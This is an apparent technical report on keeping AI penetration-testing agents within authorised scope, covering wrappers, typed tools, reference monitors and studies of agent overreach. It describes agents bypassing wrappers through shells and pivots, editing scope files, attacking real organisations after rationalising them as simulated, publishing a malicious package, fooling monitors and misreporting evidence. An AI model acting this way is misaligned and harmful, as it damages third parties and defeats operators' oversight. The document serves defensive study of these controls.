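A successful exploit often gives the agent a shell on the compromised host. The host and the connection to it are in scope, but the agent can now open new connections from that host. If it uses a compromised host at 10.20.0.15 to attack 10.20.1.7, the attack machine exchanges traffic only with 10.20.0.15, so its scope checks pass even if 10.20.1.7 is out of scope.

The guarantee that an executed action stays in scope therefore covers only the first connection. Even an agent with a fixed tool set can get a shell this way if one of its tools accepts free text for a session or a remote host. A firewall on the attack machine wouldn't help either, because it inspects the same permitted traffic as the wrapper.

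Human testers have always had this freedom, subject to their rules of engagement. SANS's *Got Meterpreter Pivot* suggests installing Nmap on the compromised machine for speed, "if allowed as per the rules of engagement". A scanner installed there bypasses the operator's wrapper and has no exclusion list unless the agent supplies one. Forbidding the agent to install software narrows its options, but it can often use programs already on the machine ("living off the land").

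### Replacing free text

Wrappers can restore some control by replacing the command string with typed arguments, which are separate fields with defined meanings. A port scan might have one field for the target, one for the ports and a choice of three speeds. The wrapper checks each field and builds the command itself. HydraSight uses this approach, accepts only listed programs, rejects characters with a special meaning to the shell, and sends every command through a single enforcement point. By default, it requires a person to confirm each action that does more than read.

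The fields have to describe what the values mean, not just their format. Metasploit's server accepts module options as pairs of names and simple values, so every option is technically typed, but the server treats both a target address and a page title as text. To make scope checks possible, somebody has to record which options hold targets, callback addresses and proxies for each module the agent may use.

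With typed arguments, a developer has to define every tool, and the agent loses any option the developer left out. The loss may be small for routine work. In *Hackers or Hallucinators* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a testing system called CyberStrikeAI achieved similar scores with a full and a reduced set of tools. When specialised tools were missing, the systems in the study wrote Python programs instead, though this helped little on hard tasks. The main comparison used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, so the newest models may compensate better for missing tools.

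Such programs also avoid the scope check, so an operator who relies on typed arguments has to keep Python off the tool list.

A second remedy is a record that ties each session to a host, the call that opened it and any routes through it. The wrapper checks this record whenever a call contains a session number. If the client withdraws a machine during the test, the operator can also use the record to find and close every session on it. Keeping the record accurate takes some work, because sessions can close, reopen or start hours later when somebody opens a payload. The record also shows only where a command starts, not which machines it contacts.

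To control the rest, the operator can replace the free-text command with a short list of permitted actions on compromised machines. These might include listing the user accounts, reading the network settings and trying a known password on one other host. For the password attempt, the agent has to put the destination in a typed field. The wrapper can check that field before it sends the instruction, even though the resulting traffic will start on the compromised machine. The field should hold an address rather than a name, because the compromised machine may resolve a name to a different address. HydraSight has such typed actions for use after access through SSH, file transfer or a web administration page.

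### Rules on facts in Caldera

MITRE's Caldera, a platform that imitates attackers to test a network's defences, used such a list before language-model agents became common. It installs a small program on each compromised machine, and the program fetches instructions from a central server. Caldera's *Basic Usage* describes these instructions as prepared commands with gaps for values such as a user name or an address. Caldera fills each gap with a value, called a fact, that the operator supplied or an earlier command discovered.

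The operator can write rules about which facts Caldera may use. One documented example denies every address except a single block of 256, so the server discards any command that would use an address outside it. According to Caldera's *Learning the terminology*, newly discovered facts also have to pass the rules before the operation can use them. Because the server checks each address before it sends the command, the rules can cover connections that start on a compromised machine.

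The rules are easy to get wrong, however. If several match the same fact, Caldera follows the last one. For the example network, the operator has to deny everything, then allow 10.20.0.0/24, and then deny the payroll host. If the last two rules were reversed, Caldera would permit an attack on the payroll host. Caldera also keeps any command that no rule matches, so without the initial denial, the rules would block only attacks on the payroll host.

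Each rule also applies only to facts stored under one label. A rule about addresses doesn't affect addresses stored under another label or those a developer wrote directly into a command, so the operator has to read the prepared commands as well as the rules. An older edition of Caldera's *Learning the terminology* says that when the program spreads to another machine, the new copy automatically joins the same group. The operation can then run its actions there too, which makes it especially important to check the address before the program spreads.

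This design requires somebody to write each action in advance, often in separate versions for Windows, Linux and macOS. An agent that finds an unusual system can't improvise. Adding even one action with an unrestricted text field would let it improvise, but would also give it general shell access again.

| Tool or action | What to check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Port and vulnerability scanners | Every name, block, range and target file; the choice of scripts; permission to add new hosts | Other machines that an approved script contacts |
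| Crawlers and web scanners | The starting page, every link and redirect, and the outside sites from which the browser may load files | What the tested page makes the browser send to those outside sites |
| Exploit modules | The target, proxy and callback addresses | Where a payload saved as a file will run |
| Sessions and routes | The host behind each session number; the destination together with its route; the real destination of each port forward | Connections that free text starts from the compromised host |
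| Remote-execution tools | The named host | Every further host that the command contacts |
| Prepared actions on a compromised host | Each typed destination, and the fixed command itself | Side effects of the command that its author did not foresee |

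## Why can an agent with a shell get around the wrappers?

An agent with a shell can start programs that no wrapper checks. Better wrappers don't prevent this, because the operating system lets those programs open connections without going through a wrapper.

### How a connection leaves the machine

To connect to another machine's address, a running program sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On an ordinary Linux machine, the kernel grants almost every such request. It has no record of which tools the operator approved or which addresses the client authorised, because that information is in the wrapper, which is just another program.

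When a wrapper rejects a scan of 10.20.1.7, which is on the neighbour's network, it doesn't start the scanner, so the kernel never receives a connection request. If the agent runs the same scan from a shell, the shell starts the scanner without going through the wrapper, and the scanner sends the kernel that request.

To state this formally, let *C* be the set of connections that the agent can cause its machine to open, where a connection is a program paired with a destination. Let *M* be the part of *C* that passes through a wrapper. The wrappers guarantee that no connection in *M* leaves the authorised scope, but they guarantee nothing about the rest of *C*. They cover everything the agent can do only if

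*C* = *M*.

Suppose only three programs on an attack machine can open connections: a scanner, a web client and Python. Each can reach all 512 addresses in the two example networks, so *C* has 3 × 512 = 1,536 members. Each program has 257 forbidden destinations, for a total of 771 forbidden connections. If the agent can start the scanner only through a wrapper, the wrapper blocks 257 of these but leaves open the 514 that use the web client or Python. If the wrapped scanner is the agent's only tool, *C* shrinks to the scanner's 512 connections, all of which are in *M*, and no forbidden connection remains open.

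On a real machine, *C* can grow, because an agent with a shell can add programs. The agent still couldn't leave its scope if every connection outside *M* led to an authorised machine, but something other than the wrapper, such as a firewall, would have to ensure that.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972) made the same argument about human users in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. Anderson and a panel of experts assumed that one of these users might be hostile. Keeping outsiders away from the computer would not help against such a user, who would already have a legitimate account.

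The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

A wrapper checks only the commands that go through it, and an agent with a shell can run commands directly. If the shell and the wrapper run on the same machine under the same user account, the agent can usually also edit the wrapper's code or its scope file.

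Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. For input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this check switched off. Even if the operating system counted as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Similarly, an operator who counts the shell as part of the monitor must also count every program the shell can start.

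Anderson thought that the computers of 1972 could safely run a shared database query system if trustworthy people had built it and two conditions held. Users had to have "only the facilities of the query system at their disposal", and they had to be unable to use those facilities for general programming. A fixed tool set for a hacking agent has the same design and depends on the same two conditions.

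*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access, among eight principles for designing secure systems. It applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. A harness therefore violates the principle if it briefly gives the agent an open shell to install or repair its tools, even if every later call goes through a wrapper.

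Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around an object, with one door and a guard who checks everyone who enters. A wrapper is the guard, and the wall is whatever prevents the agent from opening connections in other ways. An ordinary machine with a shell has no such wall, so the agent can open connections without using the wrapper.

### Installed programs, scripts and new tools

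An agent with a shell can bypass the wrappers using programs already on the machine, a scripting language, or tools it writes or installs.

Wrapping a scanner leaves the original program on the disk, so the agent can run it directly from the shell. Ordinary Linux machines also come with programs for downloading files, looking up hostnames and logging in to other computers. The operator can delete many of these, but the machine may need some for updates.

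Scripting languages such as Python can open network connections without starting another program, so a script can do much of what a scanner does even if the operator has deleted every scanner. Removing Python is rarely practical because many attack tools are written in it.

New tools are the hardest to anticipate. If a program didn't exist when the operator wrote the list of forbidden programs, it won't be on the list, and nobody has built a wrapper for it.

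In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) describe a harmless case. They built a system that attacked a simulated company network of five Windows servers. OpenAI's o1 model planned the attack, and OpenAI's GPT-4o ran commands with administrator rights on a Kali Linux machine. The prompt gave the range of target addresses and listed management machines that the system was not allowed to attack.

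In early runs, the system installed the vulnerability scanner OpenVAS on its own initiative and upgraded the database software that OpenVAS depends on. The researchers objected only because the scanner would have needed hours to download its list of known weaknesses. They told the system not to use such scanners, and it switched to Nmap and its vulnerability scripts.

The system used its permission to run commands to install OpenVAS, a scanner nobody had given it, though Happe and Cito don't report that it attacked anything outside the test network. Wrapping every scanner already on the machine would not have covered OpenVAS. Installing software also usually means contacting download servers, which a client's scope is unlikely to mention. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at writing and installing software.

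If the agent also gets a shell on a compromised host, it can do all of this from there too.

### Why reading the command first doesn't solve this

One fix is to read each shell command before it runs and refuse it if it contains an out-of-scope address. This works for simple commands. Mantis, an AI system that looks for bugs in websites, has a similar check. According to Mantis' *Safety rails*, a script extracts the host names from each command and compares them with the scope. If a host is out of scope, the script logs a warning but lets the command run, unless the host is on a separate deny list.

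To save about 22 milliseconds per command, Mantis skips the comparison if the command contains no web address and no name of a known network tool. A command that starts a program the agent saved earlier may contain neither.

#### What the text leaves out

A shell command, like a command that an agent sends to a remote machine, might not contain its destination. For example, a script might download a list of machines from the client's web server and then contact each one. A filter could check every line of the script before it runs and not find the addresses, because the server hasn't sent them yet.

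No filter can predict in every case which addresses a program will contact. A program could run a calculation and contact 10.20.1.7 only if the calculation ends. To predict whether the program will contact that address, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation.

A filter can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't analyse, but it would then reject many of the scripts that make a shell useful. To analyse more of them, the filter would need to interpret the shell's language, Python and the options of every installed tool. It would soon be too large for the complete testing that Anderson requires.

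#### What the makers say about their own filters

Companies that make coding agents describe these limits. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code permit or forbid shell commands by their text. It explains in its documentation that a rule against a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the agent can start the same program with a differently written command.

Anthropic also calls rules that restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub. The rule doesn't match a request to GitHub if an option comes before the address, the request uses a different protocol, or a variable holds the address.

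The software does handle some variations. It splits a combined command into parts and checks each one, and it ignores certain harmless prefixes, such as a time limit. In manual mode, it asks the user about any command it can't fully analyse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

*Manage approvals and permissions*, a page in Microsoft's documentation for the code editor VS Code, describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". VS Code may miss parts of a combined command, and it treats commands for two other shells as if they were written for Bash, the most common Linux shell. Disguised commands can also evade its rules.

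If a command doesn't match a rule that permits it, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user, but a command that doesn't match the rule meant to forbid it may run. A list of permissions is therefore safer than a list of prohibitions for commands, as it is for addresses. Saltzer and Schroeder added that people quickly notice a mistake in a list of permissions but can miss one in a list of prohibitions. When nobody is watching a penetration test, a command that matches no permission should fail.

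#### Permitted programs that start others

A list of permissions can also fail because some permitted programs can start others. According to Anthropic, a rule that permits a program for running commands in a particular software environment also permits any command passed to that program. The company recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

Bash has a restricted mode that prevents users from changing directory or altering where the shell looks for programs. GNU's Bash manual calls this mode "only one component of a useful restricted environment". When a restricted shell runs a script, it starts an unrestricted second shell to run it. GNU also warns about shell escapes, where a permitted program lets a user open a new shell from inside it. It advises administrators to allow only a few verified commands and no shell scripts, and says modern systems offer more secure methods, such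 as containers, which isolate programs from the rest of the machine.

Another approach is to check the commands that a permitted program starts. Sudo, a tool that lets Linux users run chosen commands with administrator rights, has an option for this in version 1.9.8 (Sudo, 2021). An administrator can use it to let someone open a shell but forbid a particular command inside it. The option can break ordinary software. In one trial with no commands forbidden, a program for editing the password file failed because it couldn't open its text editor.

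Even when the option works, it checks which programs start, not which machines they contact. If the administrator permits Python, a script can open its own connections without starting another program, so the option checks nothing further.

An operator can make a text filter reliable by allowing only a few exact commands with no free arguments. But the agent then has a fixed set of tools, even if it still types commands.

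### One general-execution tool is enough

A tool list can look restrictive even when it includes a shell. Claude Code, for example, has a tool for fetching web pages that users can limit to certain sites. Anthropic points out that an agent allowed to use the shell can still reach other sites.

The same reasoning applies to a penetration-testing agent with twelve wrapped tools and one that runs Python. The set *C* contains every connection that any of its tools can open. If the Python tool can reach every address, so can the agent, no matter how well the other twelve check their targets. The operator can wrap the Python tool too, but that wrapper receives a program rather than a target, so it is another text filter.

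The number of tools on an agent's list is therefore a poor measure of what the agent can do. According to Microsoft, the agent in VS Code uses one tool to run any terminal command, so a list with a single entry can permit almost everything, possibly far more than a list of thirty tools with typed targets.

Removing a wrapped tool can weaken the scope check. The systems that Peng and colleagues tested turned to Python when specialised tools were missing. If the missing tool had a wrapper and Python has none, some traffic that the wrapper used to check now goes unchecked. An operator who wants to withdraw a risky scanner should therefore first remove or confine general-execution tools such as Python.

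Two tools together can also amount to a shell. If one saves text to a file and another runs a file by name, the agent can write a program and run it. Each tool may pass review on its own, especially if different people wrote them.

The operator should therefore check whether any tool, or any combination of tools, can run code that the agent wrote. If so, the agent effectively has a shell. This check applies Anderson's condition that users of the query system must be unable to do general programming with it.

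### What an incomplete wrapper is still good for

Anderson complained that the computers of 1972 had controls only "to contain accidents or errors". Such controls were no use against a hostile user, but they can help with an agent, because many of its violations may be accidents. If the agent types /23 instead of /24 in a call to a wrapped scanner, the wrapper protects the neighbour's network, even though the agent could have run the same scan from the shell.

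Some programmers deliberately use incomplete rules. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes such rules as guardrails against accidents. The instructor lets a coding agent run any shell command on a laptop except those that would cause one of about 20 kinds of well-known disasters, such as erasing a disk. For everything else, the instructor keeps copies of all important work elsewhere and reviews the agent's changes. A penetration tester can't rely on the same habits, because the tester has no backups of other people's machines.

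How much an incomplete wrapper helps depends on why the agent goes out of scope. If the agent has mistaken the target but uses the wrapped tool, the wrapper stops it. An agent determined to reach a goal may try the shell after the wrapper refuses. Instructions planted in text the agent reads are the hardest case, because their author can tell the agent to use the shell from the start.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that controls against mistakes can make any remaining breach likely to be deliberate, but they considered it wrong to claim that such controls provide security. A breach is weaker evidence of intent in an agent than in a person, because an agent may turn to the shell after a refusal only because it treats the refusal as a technical fault. Happe and Cito's system replaced OpenVAS with Nmap as soon as the prompt ruled OpenVAS out, which was what the researchers wanted. The same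 habit would be harmful if a wrapper refused a target and the agent switched to an unwrapped scanner.

If an agent stays in scope for ten tests, that is weak evidence that the wrapper works, because the agent may never have had a reason to leave. Anderson made a similar point about teams that tested computers' security by trying to break in. If a team failed, the owner learned only that this team had not found a way in.

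#### Logs

A wrapper's log can help the operator notice and respond to a violation. If the log shows that the wrapper refused a scan of 10.20.1.7 and the agent started a new script a minute later, the operator has good reason to stop the run and examine the network traffic. The log alone doesn't show which machines the script contacted, and it doesn't undo any harm to the neighbour.

Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get in, but the damage will reveal the break-in. The two considered such protection less dependable on computers, where a clever intruder can repair the damage and alter the records.

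An agent with a shell may also be able to edit the files used for scope checking. Mantis lists both its file of scope warnings and its deny list of blocked hosts as files the agent may write to freely. The operator should keep both on a machine the agent can't reach.

#### Defaults

A wrapper also makes the safe choice the default. In one of Happe and Cito's recorded plans, the model itself wrote two excluded addresses into its first scanning task. A wrapped scanner would apply those exclusions even if the model left them out of later tasks.

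A wrapper's scope checks work only when the agent chooses to use the wrapper. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people apply protection routinely only if it's easy to use, and the same is probably true of agents. A wrapper that returns clear results and explains its refusals gives the agent little reason to look for an alternative, but one that often blocks legitimate scans may lead the agent to do the rest of its scanning from the shell.

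## How often do agents with a shell leave the authorised scope?

Yu and colleagues made the most direct measurement in a controlled study they ran alongside their survey. Three in four testers who worked with a coding agent went out of scope at least once in an eight-hour test, compared with one in ten who worked without one. The study covers one model on one network, so it doesn't give a general rate, but other tests also suggest that agents often cross written limits.

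### Forty testers on one network

Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. In each pair, one person chosen at random could use Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model. Each person had eight hours, a Kali Linux attack machine, their own copy of the same network and the same written scope.

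The network had four zones, and only one accepted connections from outside. To reach the office, operations and core networks, participants had to compromise a machine in the outer zone and pivot from it. They received one starting address and the scope, and had to discover everything else. While doing so, they could come across networks outside the scope.

The researchers counted overreach attempts, which are testing actions aimed at a machine or network outside the authorised scope. Each operation against an unauthorised machine counts as one attempt, as does each scan of an unauthorised network, however many addresses and ports it covers. In the example network, scanning all 256 of the neighbour's addresses would count as one attempt, and so would trying once to log in to 10.20.1.7.

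| | Testers with the model | Testers without it | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour tests | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Tests with any overreach | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Overreach attempts in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |
| Median attempts per test | 5.5 | 0 | 73 |
| Tests with a finding on an internal machine | 13 | 3 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00098, which implies that only the tester with the model overreached in 14 pairs, and only the tester without it overreached in one. In the other five pairs, both testers overreached or neither did. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one study in a thousand.

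The total of 505 is less informative, because four people made 87.1% of the attempts, 85 to 133 each. The other 11 who overreached made 1 to 11 each. When the researchers left out those four people and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 testers with the model had still overreached, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

Without supervision, the agent made 73 attempts, or about nine an hour. Sixteen of the 20 testers who supervised the same agent recorded fewer, which might mean that supervision helps, but the unsupervised figure comes from a single run. The supervised runs ranged from 0 to 133 attempts, so another unsupervised run could have given a very different number.

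#### What explains the gap

Both groups had a shell on the same kind of attack machine, so the shell alone can't explain the difference. The study measures the effect of adding an agent that chooses and runs commands in that shell.

Part of the gap may arise because more testers with the model broke into the internal networks, where they had more chances to stray out of scope. However, at least 2 of the 15 testers who overreached had no findings on an internal machine, and the agent alone made its 73 attempts without a foothold on any of those machines.

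Speed probably matters too, because an agent can run many more commands in eight hours than a person can type. It could therefore overreach more often even if each command were equally likely to leave the authorised scope. Yu and colleagues don't report how many commands each group ran, so readers can't compare the rates per command, though the total matters to the owners of unauthorised machines whatever the rate.

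The researchers used screen recordings for every tester, but they also had the agent's logs for the testers with the model, so they may have missed more attempts by the testers without the model. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 15 to 2, because a human tester's commands normally appear on the screen.

### What supervision caught and missed

All 20 testers with the model began by giving the agent the goal and the authorised scope. They then stepped in 1,131 times, and about a fifth of these interventions set limits on the agent or stopped what it was doing. (Some had nothing to do with scope, such as when a tester halted a slow password-guessing attack.)

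Explicitly forbidding out-of-scope testing sometimes worked. One agent identified out-of-scope targets but did not test them after the tester forbade it. Another refused, without being told to, to test networks outside the written scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run. A third went out of scope even though its tester had explicitly restricted it to the authorised networks.

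Approvals carry their own risk. In the case described earlier, the agent took a tester's choice from a list of next steps as permission to attack an unauthorised network. Testers approved the agent's proposals or let its work continue 193 times, 164 of them when the agent had paused for an answer. Yu and colleagues don't say how many of those approvals concerned targets outside the scope. A tester who answers such questions for eight hours can easily miss an unfamiliar address.

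Their survey results are consistent with this. Of the 60 respondents who mostly give the agent a whole goal and let it plan the steps, 26 (43.3%) listed scope or safety-boundary problems among their most frequent problems. The share was 25.9% among those who delegate single tasks, 16.7% among those who plan jointly with the model, and 5.6% among those who use a model only for local help, such as explaining output or drafting a command.

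These percentages don't measure how often agents overreach, because respondents could name at most two problems, and the category also includes destructive actions on permitted machines and suggestions that nobody carried out.

#### Limits of the study

Yu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other models, networks and testers. They chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because its safety refusals seldom interrupt authorised tests. A model that refuses more often might also stay in scope more often, though the two behaviours could be unrelated. The exercise also took place in an isolated laboratory, where going out of scope could not harm outsiders, so some testers may have been less careful than they would be on a client's network.

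### Tasks that can be completed only out of scope

Caldwell and colleagues tested eight models on the *ScopeBench* tasks described earlier, each with a shell and no human supervisor. The agents broke the written scope in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

Across all models, Caldwell and colleagues counted 558 violations in 1,440 runs, or 39%. In 227 of the violations, the agent submitted the secret, and the benchmark's model judge flagged the other 331. Correcting for legitimate runs that the judge wrongly flagged lowers the range to between about 4% and 62%.

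More capable models did not consistently violate the scope more often. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the tasks when no scope applied and violated the scope in 30% of runs when one did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71% of the tasks and violated the scope in 66% of runs. The model with the lowest violation rate could complete only 12% of the tasks, so it may have stayed in scope partly because it was unable to leave.

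Caldwell and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution. Some of the violations they counted were forbidden actions on permitted machines, which Yu and colleagues would not count as overreach. Still, agents evidently go out of scope even when they haven't reached a dead end. The testers' network offered plenty of authorised work, yet 15 of the 20 runs with the model went out of scope.

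### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 evaluation runs, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of these runs hit the same company, so the six runs made up three incidents.

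Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the secret, so the models did not break a written scope. According to the July report, they attacked real systems because they believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

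The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company's website was real but attacked it anyway, on the grounds that the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, in which case its plan would be "NOT okay". It then argued itself back to the view that everything was simulated, and published a malicious Python package that 15 outside systems installed, an effect that no check of target addresses would catch.
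- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's systems, later concluded that they were real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

#### A less innocent explanation

In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis that partly withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic also concluded that the models had been biased towards interpretations of the evidence that let them continue. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run one at a time, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as real.

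The research model may also have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Two of the models might have stopped earlier if they had been able to quit. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the exit command did not work. It tried seven more times before the run ended. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target. A penetration-testing harness should therefore include a working way to end a task early.

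#### How much a reminder helps

Opus 4.7 acted against the real website in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed the company was real barely changed this rate. Adding a notice from the website that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic replayed attacks by Mythos 5 from the middle and inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the message. A written scope can therefore become much less effective long before it drops out of the model's context. However, a model that reads the scope before it has done anything wrong may follow it more reliably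 than one already in the middle of an attack.

#### Why one in 23,500 is not the risk

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this fraction doesn't measure how likely an agent is to overreach. Anthropic searched runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and it doesn't report how many had an open connection. It also looked for break-ins, so a run in which the model only scanned a stranger's machine might not be counted.

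The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar accident the same month, in a much smaller sample. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute as finding unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The institute's technical paper describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

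Newer models seem to do better but still take harmful actions. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

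### The missing comparison

In the tests by Yu, Caldwell and Anthropic, no wrapper checked the agent's targets against a list of authorised ones. The results therefore show how far agents stray from scope when only instructions restrict them, though in Anthropic's incidents the instructions didn't define a scope. The tests didn't measure how often an agent turns to the shell after a wrapper blocks a target, or how much out-of-scope activity a fixed tool set would prevent.

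No published study appears to have run the same agent both with wrapped tools and with a shell, and counted how often it left the authorised scope in each case. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using *ScopeBench* to test restricted tool sets, but they have not done so.

The closest results come from outside penetration testing. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that share data between organisations, cites an experiment on controlling which tools an agent may call. With instructions alone, 48.5% to 68.5% of the calls were unauthorised. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered this to between 4% and 37%, and hiding the forbidden tools from the agent lowered it to zero. The zero is expected because the agent had no other way to use the hidden tools, whereas an agent with a shell can use it to reach a forbidden machine.

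*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) studies an attack agent, using a study plan fixed in advance. The experiment removed the stage that checks the agent's findings but left the scope check in place, so it can't show what the scope check contributes.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) is a better model for the missing experiment. It tests whether an agent working for one hotel can read another hotel's records, keeping the task the same and changing only the design of the tools. In one version, the tools have no field for naming another hotel. The paper takes its results from the tool server's log rather than from what the agent reports. It also records whether the agent tried to read the other hotel's records, which separates agents that were blocked from agents that never tried.

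### An experiment that would settle it

A comparison for penetration testing would use the same model, network, task, written scope and time limit throughout, and change only how the agent can act. It needs three setups:

- wrapped tools only;
- a shell only;
- both together, which shows how often the agent uses the shell to reach a machine that a wrapper has refused.

The network would contain decoys, which are machines outside the scope that the experimenters own and use to attract the agent. In the example network, they could stand in for the payroll host and the machines in 10.20.1.0/24. Each decoy should test a different way of leaving the scope. One might accept a password that the agent finds on an authorised machine, another might have a name similar to the client's, and an authorised web page might contain planted instructions to attack a third. Some tasks should have a permitted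 solution and others should not, because *ScopeBench* covers only tasks without one.

Experimenters should count overreach from captured network traffic because the agent's own account is less reliable. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one report written with the model's help attributed stolen credentials to 10.11.36.5, although the evidence showed they came from 10.11.36.99. In 46 of the *ScopeBench* runs, the agent obtained the secret by going outside the authorised scope but never submitted it. An agent's reasoning can also mislead an observer. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

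The recorders have to be on the network and at the decoys, where the agent can't edit the records. A recorder on the attack machine would also miss traffic that starts on a compromised host. The experimenters should first record the network with no agent present, so they don't mistake routine traffic between machines for an attack.

If experimenters measured only traffic, an agent with wrapped tools would look well behaved even if it kept calling them on forbidden targets. The wrappers should log refused calls, and the experimenters should report these separately from traffic that reached a decoy. The main result should be the share of runs with any overreach, because a few extreme runs can dominate a total, as four testers did in the study by Yu and colleagues.

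Decoys can't fully reproduce the systems neighbouring a real client's. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was fake. An agent that recognises a decoy might attack it more freely than it would attack a stranger's real server. More realistic decoys would reduce this problem, but the experimenters would need to confirm that the network is not connected to the internet.

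#### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent with wrapped tools completes 60 runs without any overreach. If its true chance of overreaching in one run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

Even 60 runs without an overreach are compatible with a true rate of about 5%. At that rate, an operator running 20 tests would have a 63% chance of at least one overreach. An evaluator would need 299 clean runs to lower the upper limit on the rate to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

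Sixty runs per setup would be plenty to detect a gap as wide as 15 of 20 runs versus 2 of 20, but not enough to certify that wrapped tools are safe. To certify that, the operator also needs to show that every route to the network goes through the scope check, and use the runs to look for mistakes in the wrappers.

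## Does a fixed tool set make an agent weaker at attacking networks?

An operator who removes an agent's shell might get a safer test that finds fewer weaknesses. Most researchers who build testing agents let them run Python code, and Peng and colleagues conclude that access to Python or a shell has "significant inherent advantages". But in the main experiment on this question, agents using 2025 models broke into far more networks with five prepared tasks than with a shell. Newer models do much better with a shell, so the older result is a poor guide to how much a fixed tool set weakens an agent today.

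### Five tasks in place of a shell

*Incalmo* (2025), by Singer, Lucas and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, describes a system that splits an attack between a language model and ordinary code. They first posted the work in January 2025 and later extended it to more networks and newer models.

The model plans by choosing among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another host, gaining higher privileges, searching a host for data and passwords, and copying data out. Ordinary code then carries out the task. To move to another host, for example, the code looks up the weaknesses that earlier scans found there, searches a library for a matching exploit and runs it. It also installs a small program on the new host so that later tasks can send commands there.

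Incalmo keeps a database of the hosts, services and passwords it has found and computes which hosts the agent could attack next. The model can query both, so it doesn't need to keep every scan result in its context.

One of the test networks copies the network of Equifax, a credit agency that lost data from 48 databases in a 2017 breach. In a recorded run, the model scanned the outer network and took over a web server that gave it no further access. It then tried a second web server, searched it, found passwords for the databases, took over the databases and copied out the data. The researchers' solution for this network has 246 steps, but the model had to make only a few decisions because the code handled the details.

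### Thirty-seven networks against three

Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with a shell agent on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. An algorithm generated 30, and the researchers designed the other 10 by hand. The goal was to steal data or gain full control of certain important hosts. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each had five trials of up to 75 minutes per network. The researchers and an expert at a leading AI company wrote the shell agent's prompt.

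Incalmo captured at least one important host or data file in 37 of the 40 networks, while the shell agent did so in 3.

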